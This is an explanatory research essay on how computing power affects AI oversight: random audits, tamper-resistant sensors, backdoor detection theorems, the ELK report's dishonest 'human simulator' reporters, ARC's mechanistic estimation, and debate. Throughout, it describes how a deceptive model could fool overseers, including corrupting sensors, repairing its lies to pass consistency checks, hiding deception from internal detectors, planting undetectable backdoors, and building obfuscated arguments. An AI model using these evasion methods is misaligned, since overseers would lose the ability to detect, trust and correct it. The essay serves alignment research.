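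The check also has to reveal the truth. Suppose the auditor reads the invoices instead of visiting the warehouse, and recognises only one false answer in five. Each check then has a 1% chance of exposing a lie, and the chance that all the lies escape rises to 0.99^90, or 40%. An unbounded model could do even better by choosing only lies that the auditor never recognises, so computing power matters again when the check relies on human judgment. Christiano and colleagues note in the ELK report that labels recording what really happened would put them in a better position than human judgments do, but such labels are hard to get when the tampering is too subtle for people to notice.

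Random checks are also poor at catching rare lies. To have a 99% chance of catching at least one, the auditor needs about 460 checks if 1% of the answers are false, and about 4,600 if 0.1% are. If only one answer in the 10,000 is false, 90 checks have a 0.9% chance of finding it, and that answer might be the one that matters. The Alignment Research Center therefore tells its researchers never to assume that a model does well on average because it did well on 100 random inputs. It wants to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic without waiting for an example.

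An auditor can improve the odds of catching an important lie by checking the most important answers more often, or can attach a penalty to lying. With a 0.9% chance of being caught, a lie stops being worthwhile once the penalty is about 110 times the gain. The penalty is a cost of the kind Spence described, and the model can't offset it with more computation. But it deters only a model that has something to lose.

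### Sensors the model can't reach

A scale in the warehouse protects the auditor in another way. The model may be able to compute exactly which reading would support its lie, but it still has to make that reading reach the auditor. It might break into the network that carries the data, persuade an employee to change the record, or get someone to move the goods. "Unbounded" describes only the model's computation, so the critic must say separately which of these the model can do.

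Using several sensors helps only if the model can't defeat them all with a single attack. If the model has an independent 10% chance of corrupting each of three sensors, it corrupts all three one time in a thousand. But if all three report through the same computer, the model can fake all three readings by breaking into that computer.

Computation can also help a model gain access. A model that can search without limit will find any flaw in the software it can reach, so a networked scale's security depends partly on limits to the model's computation, unlike that of a clerk who writes down the weight on paper. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack that corrupts a computer's memory through a property of transistors that humans don't understand. They recommend independent sensors, but call the approach "at best an empirical contingency" because it might fail against sufficiently sophisticated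 plans. They also dislike having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system meant to guard it.

### Looking inside the model

An overseer can read every number in a neural network, whereas an auditor can't read an employee's mind. This gives the overseer a further signal, but its value depends on how much computation the overseer can spend interpreting the numbers. The signal can also become less reliable when a model is trained against it. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model against a detector that reads its internals can teach the model to hide its deception.

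The most exact results concern backdoors. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently when an input contains a secret trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study backdoors as a stand-in for a model that behaves well in training and badly once it notices that training is over. They analyse a game between an attacker and a detector, using functions that answer yes or no:

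1. The attacker chooses an original function from some class, and a probability distribution over inputs.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function from the same class. It must give a different answer on the trigger, but may differ from the original on at most a small share of inputs, called ε.
4. The detector receives either the original function with a random input, or the altered function with the trigger. It must say which.

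The trigger must be random. An attacker who could choose it could take two functions that agree almost everywhere and present an input on which they differ. The detector could not determine which function was the original.

With unlimited computation, the detector's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(d × ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor" and d is the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible pattern of yes and no answers. For neural networks it is roughly comparable to the number of parameters, according to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*.

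For a class with a VC dimension of one million and an altered function that differs from the original on one input in a billion, the proof gives the detector at least about a 98.5% chance of winning. If the altered function differs on much more than one input in a million, the detector may do no better than guessing.

The detector wins by training fresh models on the suspect function's answers. In this example, each fresh model learns from about 200 million random inputs and has at most a 20% chance of seeing one on which the two functions differ, so most of the fresh models learn the original behaviour. The detector takes their majority answer on the input it received, and raises the alarm if that answer differs from the suspect function's. Rarity makes misbehaviour hard to find with random checks, but it helps this detector, which already has the suspicious input. An overseer would have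 to run this test on every input as it arrives.

The theorem puts no limit on the attacker's computing power, so this signal survives an unbounded attacker. But the detector takes exponential time. Any class of functions that a program can learn in polynomial time has a fast detector, which also works against an unbounded attacker.

Some fast detectors work without learning anything. One example is a detector for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. In a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints, fewer than one random input in a million reaches an endpoint 30 or more questions deep. An attacker who wants to change the answer on only a tiny share of inputs generally has to use a very deep endpoint, so the detector counts the questions and flags the input if there are too many. Christiano and colleagues call this kind of defence mechanistic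 because it examines how the function arrived at its answer.

Cryptographic work also proves that checkers with limited computing power can't detect some planted behaviours. Christiano and colleagues show this for Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which can express about as much as neural networks can. Under cryptographic hardness assumptions, no polynomial-time detector can do noticeably better than chance against every attack on such circuits, even when it is given the trigger. A detector with unlimited computing power would almost always succeed at the same task. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that similar limits apply to filters that see only a model's inputs and outputs.

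It is unclear how far this applies to a model that becomes deceptive in ordinary training. ARC argues that planted differences would probably be rare enough for the unlimited detector, because training would correct a model that misbehaved often. But the trigger would depend on the model's reasoning about whether it was still in training, rather than being random. The fresh models might also become deceptive for the same reasons as the original. ARC puts more hope in mechanistic defences and in watching the model during training.

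### Later results on detection

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes a case in which the attacker can't keep an advantage. If an attacker teaches a model a backdoor's trigger rule only through the labels on training examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training procedure. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction of the rule rose together when the rule was easy, and neither did better than chance when it was cryptographically hard. However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, and the result doesn't cover an attacker who edits the model's weights directly.

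Even an overseer with unlimited computing power may be unable to tell reliably whether a network has been tampered with. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) studies networks whose first layer is random and fixed. A dishonest trainer can secretly plant a backdoor that lets them find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same. The tampered network is statistically so close to an honest one that no amount of computation can reliably distinguish them. An unlimited overseer could still find such inputs by exhaustive search, even though finding them wouldn't show whether anyone had tampered with the network. It would therefore do better to search for the dangerous behaviour than for evidence of tampering.

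Other theorems give one side a definite advantage in computing power instead of an unlimited amount. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) considers attackers who send a model misleading inputs and defenders who try to answer correctly or flag the attack. It proves that for any learnable classification task, one side can win with roughly the square of the other side's resources. Ignoring constants, either some attack that uses a trillion steps beats every defender limited to a million, or some defence that uses a trillion steps withstands every attacker limited to a million. The theorem doesn't determine which side wins on a particular task.

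For tasks with many valid answers, Gluch and colleagues also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that a defender can gain by computing after the attack arrives. In their example, attackers with far fewer resources than the trainer can defeat any fixed model, but a defender who does some extra computation on each batch of inputs can withstand attackers with about as many resources as the trainer. An overseer with limited compute may therefore do better to save some of it for when a suspicious input arrives.

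## How much computation must a dishonest model do in the Eliciting Latent Knowledge counterexamples?

The ELK report contains the best-known attacks on alignment schemes. Its main counterexamples depend on how much computation lying takes compared with honesty, and they don't require a model with unlimited computing power. A human simulator has to work out what people would believe, while a direct translator has to find the true answer inside a predictor that may be far larger than any person's model of the world. If lying takes less computation, training may favour the dishonest model. The builder therefore tries to make lying require more computation, and the breaker looks for a way to lie that requires less.

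### When the person who tampered writes the labels

The first scheme trains the reporter on the judgments of people who watch the footage, so a reporter that copies those people makes no mistakes in training. The builder first improves this by having a trusted person operate the SmartVault, try to fool the observers, and then label what really happened.

Christiano and colleagues imagine a camera with 100 software flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and builds a plan around flaw 9. An observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. In training, a reporter that imitates the observer therefore gives the wrong answer, while the direct translator gives the right one.

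The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a far more thorough observer who checks for all 100 flaws. Ideally, this reporter would make every inference that a person's knowledge could support, but that can take exponential time. For example, if an operator encrypted a message, an equally clever observer would have to try an enormous number of possible texts to recover it. Because perfect inference is intractable, the breaker instead proposes a reporter that makes the best inferences it can.

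The weaker reporter is good enough because it only needs to find flaws that the predictor finds. If the predictor correctly foresees normal-looking footage after an attack on flaw 9, it must have identified flaw 9, and the breaker assumes that the reporter can identify it too. If the predictor misses the flaw, so does the direct translator, which then gains no advantage. The dishonest reporter therefore has to match the predictor only on tricks that people could understand.

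The two reporters differ later, when the SmartVault uses a trick that humans don't know about, such as the attack on computer memory through an unfamiliar property of transistors. A person who set off that attack would probably have done so by accident and would be as surprised as any observer. No matter how thorough it is, a reporter that imitates people would say that the diamond is safe.

### When explaining costs more than training

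If human knowledge is too narrow, the builder can try using AI assistants to run experiments, propose theories and explain the results until people understand everything that the SmartVault's model has learned. Christiano and colleagues generously assume that methods such as debate and iterated amplification produce assistants that describe their findings as honestly as they can.

The predictor learned by gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts a network's numbers little by little to reduce its errors. The breaker replies that explaining a fact to people may take more computation than learning it this way. For example, AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, but a system that could also explain why each protein folds as it does might take much more computation to train.

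Suppose a company spends $100 million on training the predictor and will spend another $10 million on an honest reporter. If the assistants would need $1 billion to teach people everything the predictor knows, the company can afford only a hundredth of that. The dishonest reporter reasons from the best understanding of the world that $10 million can buy, and it passes every test that people with that understanding can set.

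This counterexample gives the model no extra computing power. It works because a competitive scheme leaves the overseer with few resources, and it would fail if people could do as much science as they liked. A critic who uses it should therefore explain why teaching people what the model knows would take more resources than training the model.

The builder can also replace the lesson with imitative generalisation, a proposal in which developers search directly for the changes to people's beliefs that would best help them predict the footage. This search takes about as much computation as training the predictor. The breaker replies that the best beliefs for prediction may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, so people who adopted them could label only the footage itself.

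Christiano and colleagues don't think this is hopeless, because recognising a correspondence may take much less work than discovering the theory. They compare it to being given the code for a simulation we live in. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the rules, but perhaps only a few years to find the tables and chairs in the code. They want a description of how people would recognise the right correspondence, even if nobody would have time to follow it.

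### Charging the reporter for its time

Better labels alone don't separate the two reporters, so the builder turns to how each one computes its answers. Training can minimise

errors on the training questions + λ × computation time,

where λ is a number that sets how heavily time counts. If neither reporter makes any errors, the faster one wins. The builder hopes that this will be the direct translator, which looks up something the predictor has already worked out, while the human simulator has to reason through a person's whole picture of the world to answer even one question.

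The breaker first makes the predictor bigger. Christiano and colleagues consider one with 10^13 variables, where the direct translator might have to look at many of them to answer even a simple question. If the translator had to read one variable in a thousand, at one step each, it would take 10^10 steps. A human simulator that needed 10^9 steps would be ten times faster.

But the human simulator may also need more computation as the SmartVault's plans become more complicated, because it makes the best inferences it can. The direct translator can reuse inferences that the predictor had to make anyway. If harder training cases pushed the human simulator up to 10^12 steps, the direct translator would be a hundred times faster.

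The breaker's last reply is that the training cases may not be hard in the right way. An encrypted message is very hard to infer, but the predictor couldn't infer it either, so the direct translator would do no better than the human simulator. The builder needs cases that the predictor has solved but that still take a lot of computation for anyone reasoning from human knowledge. There must also be no shortcut that lets the human simulator handle those cases with less computation. Christiano and colleagues can't rule out that such a dataset exists, and they say this counterexample leaves much more hope than the earlier ones.

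"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also describes a small world in which the amounts of computation are easier to compare. This world is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three simple rules. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and think in terms of objects, such as one that always moves diagonally. To report whether such an object is present, the direct translator must match every cell in its pattern, so a pattern with ten times as many cells takes ten times as much computation. The human simulator reasons about whole objects, and Christiano and colleagues assume that its computation grows more slowly, so lying can take less computation than honesty once the patterns are large enough.

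Both reporters in this example do a finite and fairly ordinary amount of computation. The model size at which lying takes less computation than honesty could be different in a real model, whose reasoning is messier than a tidy network of variables. As a simplified illustration, Christiano and colleagues suggest that a method that works on a tidy model with up to a billion parameters might work on a messy one with up to a trillion.

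### Charging the reporter for what it reads

The builder can also penalize the reporter for the computation the predictor did to produce the information the reporter uses. A human simulator seems to need the predicted footage, which the predictor computes last, because its answers depend on what people will see. A direct translator can use just the predictor's earlier computation of where the diamond is.

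Suppose a robber covers the camera with a picture of the room, takes the diamond and leaves, and the picture tears an hour later. The honest reporter can answer "No, the diamond is gone" once the predictor has predicted the theft. The human simulator can't answer until the predictor has also worked out whether the picture will tear, because people would realise what had happened if it did. Christiano and colleagues also count the reporter's own computation against it. Otherwise the reporter could read only the predictor's earliest information and redo the rest of the predictor's work without penalty.

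In the breaker's reply, a more careful robber tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. When the tampering is complete, the predictor hasn't yet computed whether the theft will happen, but it is already clear that people will never believe it did. A reporter can therefore finish early by answering "The diamond is safe" at that point.

The reporter does this by searching for any argument that settles either what is true or what people will believe. Such a search can easily save more computation than it uses. If the next part of the predictor's work takes a billion steps, and a million-step search has a 1% chance of making it unnecessary, the search avoids ten million steps of that work on average. Training could therefore favour such searches if they ever help on the training questions.

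A shortage of computation creates this failure, so a critic who described only an unbounded model would miss it.

In some of the breaker's counterexamples, the dishonest reporter needs even less computation. A direct translator is specific to one predictor, while a human simulator would work with any predictor that produces footage, so the builder might penalise reporters that work with many predictors. But a human simulator could store a description of its own predictor, check one random detail against it before each answer, and output nonsense if the detail doesn't match. It would then work with only one predictor. The check takes almost no time, and the description takes little space if the predictor's rules are simple, as they would be if it applied the same physical laws to every atom.

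### Can a liar keep its story straight?

The reporters discussed so far consider each situation separately. The builder's most promising idea is to compare their answers across many situations. If an overseer chooses at random from exponentially many possible situations, a dishonest reporter can't predict which other answers its own must be consistent with, so answering honestly might take the least computation.

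In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues compare this with a result about provers and verifiers. A single prover can find the most convincing thing to say using an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, though it may need exponential time. That limits what it can prove to a weak verifier. Two provers who can't communicate must plan answers that will convince the verifier whatever it asks either of them, and they generally can't find such a plan even in exponential time. As a result, honesty is the best strategy for a much wider range of questions.

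Copies of a reporter can learn a shared strategy in training, just as suspects can agree on one before the police separate them, but no copy should see the questions that the others receive. If every false story contradicted itself often enough for random questions to expose it, even a reporter with unlimited computing power could not find a lie that worked. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask first whether a successful lie exists, and then whether a reporter can find it with little computation.

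"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" suggests that some successful lie probably always exists. If none did, consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth, but people also rely on habits such as preferring simple theories that have worked before. The paper also suggests that a reporter might sometimes find the lie with little computation. What looks consistent to people depends mostly on their own picture of the world, so the computation needn't grow with the size of the predictor. The paper calls the resulting contest the "look consistent game".

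### A correlation that gives the liar away

Eliciting Latent Knowledge gives a worked example in which a robber will take the diamond unless the SmartVault stops them. Over a certain set of plans, the SmartVault stops the robber 1% of the time. Another 1% of the time, the plan tampers with the camera so that the diamond looks safe. The diamond therefore looks safe about 2% of the time.

Some of these plans include a harmless-looking action, X, such as repeatedly reading the same memory location. The predictor accounts for the fact that X can corrupt nearby memory and eventually the camera, so it puts the chance of tampering after X at 49%. People can see X in the plan but don't know what it does, so they still put the chance at 1%. After X, the predictor gives the diamond about a 50% chance of looking safe, while people give it 2%.

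The human simulator combines these two views as follows:

1. It takes the footage from the predictor, so the diamond looks safe in 50% of cases.
2. For each of those cases, it works out what a person would conclude. Before seeing the footage, the person thought a successful defence and tampering equally likely, at 1% each, and so now gives each a chance of about 50%.
3. It therefore reports tampering with a probability of 50% × 50% = 25%, and a safe diamond with the same probability.

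It almost never reports both, because once tampering has explained the footage, a person has no particular reason to think that the SmartVault also stopped the robber. Christiano and colleagues give the probability of both as 0.5%, but their own method gives about 0.25%. A person expects both in 0.01% of all cases, which is 0.5% of the cases where the diamond looks safe, and the diamond looks safe only half the time. Either figure is far below the roughly 6% (25% × 25%) expected if the two events were independent.

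The size of the gap depends on how wrong people are. Suppose people treat the two events as independent and think the diamond will look safe with probability p, while the predictor assigns this probability q. The human simulator then reports both events p/q times as often as independence would imply. Here p/q is 2% / 50%, or 1/25. If people overestimated how often the diamond would look safe, p/q would be greater than 1, and the two events would occur together suspiciously often.

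The direct translator reports tampering 49% of the time, a safe diamond 1% of the time and both about 0.5% of the time, as expected if the two are independent. In a real building they might not be independent, since the SmartVault might have the resources either to tamper or to keep the diamond safe, but not both. The human simulator would still make the two look more negatively correlated than they are.

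An overseer can use this without understanding X. The overseer asks the reporter about many plans that include X and records whether the diamond looks safe, whether it is safe, and whether anyone tampered with the camera. If the diamond looks safe more often than people expected, the overseer knows which way a human simulator's answers would be biased, and training can penalise answers with that bias.

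### How the liar repairs the pattern

A dishonest reporter that anticipates the check can correct its answers before giving them. Christiano and colleagues sketch how:

1. Start with the human simulator's answers.
2. Look for a feature of the current plan, like X, that would make two of the reported events look suspiciously related.
3. Find out whether people overestimate or underestimate the visible result, which shows whether the events will seem too opposed or too closely linked.
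4. Adjust the answers in the other direction without changing the predicted footage.
5. Repeat this for enough features to reduce the penalty.

In the diamond example, the reporter could raise both probabilities to 29.3% and report both events 8.6% of the time. Since 29.3% × 29.3% is 8.6%, the suspicious correlation disappears. The diamond still looks safe in 50% of cases, because 29.3% + 29.3% − 8.6% = 50%.

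| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.5% as published, 0.25% recalculated | 6% |
| Repaired human simulator | 29.3% | 29.3% | 8.6% | 8.6% |

The repaired reporter passes this check although it calls the diamond safe about 29 times as often as it should. It can even overcorrect, and so look more consistent than the direct translator. An honest reporter may get a small penalty because people expect some patterns that don't exist in the world. Christiano and colleagues say they have very little idea whether this is fatal to schemes based on consistency.

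### What the repair costs

Most of the repair involves only the human picture of the world, so the computation it needs doesn't grow with the size of the predictor. The exception is step 3, where the reporter has to find how people's expectations differ from the predictor's output. The obvious way is to run the predictor on several plans that include X. If the predictor is enormous, that could take more computation than answering truthfully.

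The breaker avoids this with an intermediate model, which has somewhat more knowledge than people and far less than the predictor. In Christiano and colleagues' example, the human model has size N, the intermediate model has size 2N and the predictor has size 10^12 × N. If the intermediate model and people differ on the effect of X, people are probably wrong, and the reporter has the direction it needs.

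Suppose the number of steps needed to run a model is proportional to its size. A thousand runs of the intermediate model then take 2,000N steps, and a thousand runs of the predictor take 10^15 × N. A direct translator that read just one in a million of the predictor's variables would still need 10^6 × N steps, 500 times as many as the repair. Answering honestly would take fewer steps than the repair only if the translator could read fewer than about one variable in 500 million.

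A builder can challenge these assumed sizes. A model twice the size of the human one may miss most of what a model a trillion times larger understands. The reporter would then fail the check whenever X was a trick that only the predictor knew. The breaker can answer that the reporter needs only the direction of each error, and that a slightly better model may also notice the errors large enough to look suspicious. Neither side can settle this without knowing how such errors are distributed in real models.

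Christiano and colleagues say that their argument is "very far from watertight". They think some consistency check may well give the direct translator a large advantage in computation. They say that to show the cheating strategy works, they would have to write out the checks and the algorithm precisely and verify that the algorithm passes.

A penalty may also help the builder even if honesty isn't the least penalized policy. It might force a dishonest reporter to compute the true answer along the way because that saves time, even if the reporter then outputs something else. Developers could try to extract the part that computes the true answer and discard the rest. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible, though less than 50% likely, that they could improve the penalties enough for a typical bad reporter to contain such a part.

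### A theorem that leaves out the cost

Nearly five years later, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gave the problem a precise mathematical form. It uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what. Some points in a diagram stand for facts about the world, others for the AI's decisions, and others for the reward its developers give it. If developers can't observe a fact, such as whether the sun was shining when someone wrote a weather report, no arrow runs directly from that fact to the reward.

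The paper defines an honest answer as the one the AI considers most probable given what it has observed. A robustly capable AI chooses the best available policy no matter how its environment changes. The counterpart of the human simulator is an "evaluation simulator", which gives whatever answer its evaluator would believe. The evaluator may be a person or some other checking mechanism.

They prove that if such an evaluator's feedback in training contains mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, every robustly capable AI becomes an evaluation simulator. They also prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator, provided the training method doesn't favor any robustly capable AI over another. In one example, an engineer correctly labels simple code as working or broken. An AI could learn to spot broken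 code or learn to predict the engineer's label, and the difference would appear only with code whose faults the engineer can't see.

The second result confirms the worry behind the first round of the ELK game, but it doesn't refute the proposals in later rounds, which penalize time or what the reporter reads to make training favor one reporter over another. Friedl and colleagues ignore the possibility that one party reasons better because it has more computing power. They assume that everyone makes the best possible use of their picture of the world, the kind of perfect inference that the ELK report had called intractable. They also assume that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so the direct translator has no difficult translation to do. Their theorem therefore can't determine whether lying takes less computation than honesty.

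More practical work also tries to make training favor honest models. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) varies how reliable the evaluator is during training and tells the model which kind it faces. When people use the model, they ask it to answer as if the evaluator were ideal. This relies on models knowing more than they say, and there is some evidence that they do, since they can often estimate whether their own answers are correct. A breaker would reply that the model might picture the best evaluator people could build, who would still miss whatever lies outside human knowledge. The breaker doesn't have to assume any extra computing power for this failure, only that the model misinterprets "ideal".

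### The overseer's budget in ARC's current work

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since changed the task and specified more exactly how much computation the overseer may use. *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes ARC's aim to beat random sampling at understanding what a neural network will do. Random sampling means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. The overseer's method must be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation.

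Suppose that one run of a network takes a trillion steps and that the overseer has enough compute for 10,000 runs. The overseer can then use 10^16 steps on any other method. If the next network takes ten times as many steps per run, the compute needed for 10,000 runs also grows tenfold. The overseer's compute grows with the model's, as in the ELK game, but now we can say exactly how much the overseer has.

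The alternative is a mechanistic estimate, which relies on how the network works instead of generalising from a sample. The Alignment Research Center illustrates the difference by asking what share of the whole numbers up to 2^30, or about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. Suppose 520 of 1,000 checked numbers do. A sampler would estimate 52%. A mechanistic estimator might start by assuming that half of all the numbers do, with no pattern among them, and correct only for the numbers it has checked. Its estimate would rise by just 20 numbers in a billion. If its starting assumption is wrong, someone has to find the reason and supply it as advice.

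ARC's matching sampling principle, presented as a conjecture in the talk *Low probability estimation*, is that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of a given design. The first substantial result is *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), which covers a simple kind of neural network whose weights are still random. Its method starts from what is known about the inputs and calculates summary statistics, such as averages and spreads, layer by layer. In both theory and experiments, it takes substantially less computation than sampling.

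A trained network is harder because training has given it structure that random networks lack. The estimator needs advice about this structure that it can use within the budget. For example, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random starting number in principle describe the game-playing program AlphaZero completely, but anyone with only that description would have to repeat the whole training. ARC is considering a series of descriptions, each longer than the one before but quicker to run.

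In 2025, ARC imagined a single estimator, G(X | π), which estimates a quantity X using an argument π about the network. According to a later comment under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, the plan is now a family of estimators, G_m(X | π), where m is the computation budget. According to the same comment, ARC no longer seems to need a way to decide how much of an explanation to devote to each part of a network's behaviour, which had looked like one of the plan's hardest problems.

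The Alignment Research Center (ARC) still assumes that gradient descent may have shaped the network's weights to look good to its overseers, or even to deceive them, so it doesn't trust samples of the network's behaviour. It does accept samples of ordinary data, for example to estimate how often users ask for help with homework, because nothing has shaped the outside world to deceive the overseers. ARC also hopes to break a network into simple pieces that can't coordinate, much as a verifier keeps two provers apart.

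Mechanistic anomaly detection, the part of the programme closest to the original ELK problem, has made the least progress. It would flag an output that looks good for the wrong reasons, such as footage from a corrupted camera showing a safe diamond. Nobody has yet turned the idea into a precise conjecture, and ARC has mostly put it aside while it works on explaining why models perform well.

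## Does debate still work when the dishonest side has more computing power?

An overseer who can't study a model's answer in full can ask a second model to attack it. In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge with far less computing power, and training rewards the side that the judge picks. The judge doesn't have to solve the problem if the honest debater can point to the lie. So a critic who imagines a very powerful liar has to say whether the honest debater becomes more powerful too.

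### Two perfect players

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. They proved that a judge who works in polynomial time can use it to settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, even if it needs exponential time. One example is finding which player can force a win in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. On a large board, no judge could examine every way the game might continue. But if two perfect players finish the game, the judge can tell from the final position who could force a win.

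Debate works only if the players are perfect, because a weak player can lose a winning position to a stronger opponent. The 2018 proof assumes that both debaters have unbounded computing power, so it guarantees nothing when only the liar does.

Researchers did not expect real debaters to have unlimited computing power. They hoped instead that models would learn compact ways of thinking about enormous problems, and could then spell out only the disputed parts for a human judge. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano explained this hope and wrote that they had come to think it was too optimistic.

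The judge in a debate can need to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits a judge must read. Suppose two debaters disagree about the output of a circuit with 2^30 (about a billion) logic gates. One debater writes down the value of every gate, and the other names a gate whose value is wrong. The judge reads 30 bits to identify the gate and three more for its value and its two inputs, so 33 bits settle the dispute. The paper proves that for every problem in PSPACE, it is enough for the judge to read a number of bits that grows logarithmically with the problem's size. But it also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so the result doesn't limit how much the honest debater has to compute.

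### Narrowing a dispute to one step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) limits the honest debater's computing power but not the dishonest debater's. It considers a written procedure, such as a plan for reviewing scientific studies, in which some steps call for human judgement, modelled as an oracle. One debater, the defender, claims that the procedure ends in "yes", and the other, the challenger, disputes this.

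Their definition sets three limits. The honest debaters run in time P, the judge runs in time V, and the judge puts at most q questions to the oracle. For some c above 1/2 and some s below 1/2, the protocol must also satisfy two conditions:

- If the correct answer is yes, an honest defender convinces the judge with probability at least c, even against a challenger with unlimited time. Theorists call this completeness.
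- If the correct answer is no, a defender with unlimited time convinces the judge with probability at most s, provided the challenger is honest. This is soundness.

A debate is doubly efficient if P grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the judge does far less work, ideally asking the same small number of questions however long the procedure is. The debaters also use the oracle, but they predict what a person would say, so only the judge's questions take up a person's time.

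Suppose the procedure has 2^20 steps, or about a million, and a dishonest defender says that it ends in "yes" when it really ends in "no". The debate could run as follows:

1. The defender states what the computer's memory contains halfway through, after step 524,288.
2. The challenger has run the procedure too, and compares this with its own record. If the two differ, there is an error in the first half. If they match, the error must be in the second half, because the defender's final result is wrong.
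3. The debaters repeat this with the half that contains the error, then with a quarter, and so on for 20 rounds.
4. Only one step is left. The judge checks whether the defender carried it out correctly, and asks a person if it calls for human judgement.

More computing power doesn't help the defender. The procedure's starting point is correct and the claimed result is wrong, so even an unbounded defender can't name a midpoint that leaves both halves free of errors. The honest challenger only has to run the procedure, which takes on the order of T × log T steps for a procedure of length T, however much computing power the defender has.

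The judge in this version has to read 20 snapshots of the computer's memory. If the snapshots are large, the defender can instead write out the whole procedure step by step. The challenger then points to one mistaken step, and the judge reads only that step and the earlier entries it uses.

The same narrowing would work for a procedure with 2^100 steps, and the judge would need only 100 rounds. But the honest debater would have to carry out all 2^100 steps, which is infeasible. Doubly-efficient debate covers fewer problems than the 2018 result because it leaves out procedures that the honest debater couldn't finish.

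People don't always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also let the oracle's answers vary. In their example, the defender reviews studies of caffeine and learning. It leaves out one study and estimates a 3/4 chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If the challenger objects, the judge asks human raters, and the defender wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4.

The number of ratings depends on a quantity K, which measures how far small errors in these probabilities can shift the final result. If K is 1, an error of one percentage point in every predicted judgement shifts the chance of a "yes" by at most one point. The number of ratings doesn't grow with the length of the procedure, but with the constants in the published protocol, it is about 20 million even when K is 1. A better analysis could probably reduce it a great deal.

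### When the written record is too long

The honest debater's budget covers only procedures that people could check in full if they had enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this budget may be too small. A model might solve a problem in a million steps by using shortcuts it learned in training, and a person might need a million small steps to justify each shortcut. A record that people could check would then have a trillion steps, which could be far too many for the model to write.

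Debaters could try to avoid this with recursion. The defender writes out its million steps, shortcuts included, and the challenger disputes one of the shortcuts. The defender then writes out the million small steps behind that shortcut, and the challenger points to a mistake in them. The defender has written two million steps instead of a trillion, but this works only if the challenger knows which shortcut to dispute.

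### A flaw that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano tested debate by having people argue about physics problems before judges who had passed a test of careful reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was flawed, although neither could find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

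A liar can build such an argument in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the liar picks a statement A that seems equally likely to be true or false, then argues that A is true and that if A is true, F is true. Since F is false, exactly one of these two claims is false. If A is true, it is the second, and if A is false, it is the first. The liar can split each claim again in a similar way, using another statement whose truth nobody knows. After ten rounds of splitting, the argument has 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false.

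A judge with time to check ten of these claims has about a 1% chance of finding the false one. Now suppose an honest debater defends a true conclusion with 1,024 true claims, and the liar insists that one of them must be wrong but can't say which. All ten claims the judge checks will be true, but that would also happen about 99% of the time if the argument contained one false claim. A judge who started at 50% confidence in the argument would move only to 50.2% after finding ten true claims.

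RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, is a more concrete example. A quick test proves that it has smaller factors, but nobody knows a practical way to find them with an ordinary computer. A liar could claim that it has no factors below some number X and none above X, and then split each range again. A challenger who always knew which range to dispute could find the factors. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge, because the honest argument looks so different from the dishonest one, but they couldn't find a comparable sign of dishonesty in the physics arguments.

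Obfuscated arguments undo the advantage that doubly-efficient debate gives the honest side. Writing such an argument can take polynomial time while finding its flaw takes exponential time, so the liar doesn't need more computing power than its opponent. The problem doesn't affect the 2018 proof, which assumes an unbounded honest debater who would find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when honest debaters have only polynomial time, debate can establish essentially only what they could have verified by writing out and checking a whole proof.

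Judges can't just reject long arguments in which every step matters, because many honest arguments have the same structure. An expert may also be right to trust an answer because of experience that is hard to break into steps a layperson can check. One commenter suggested that the honest debater could start a separate debate about whether the argument was suspicious. Someone replied that this was the obvious next step, but that the reasons for suspicion might be hard to defend before a judge, for instance if an expert just felt that this way of setting up the problem would get messy.

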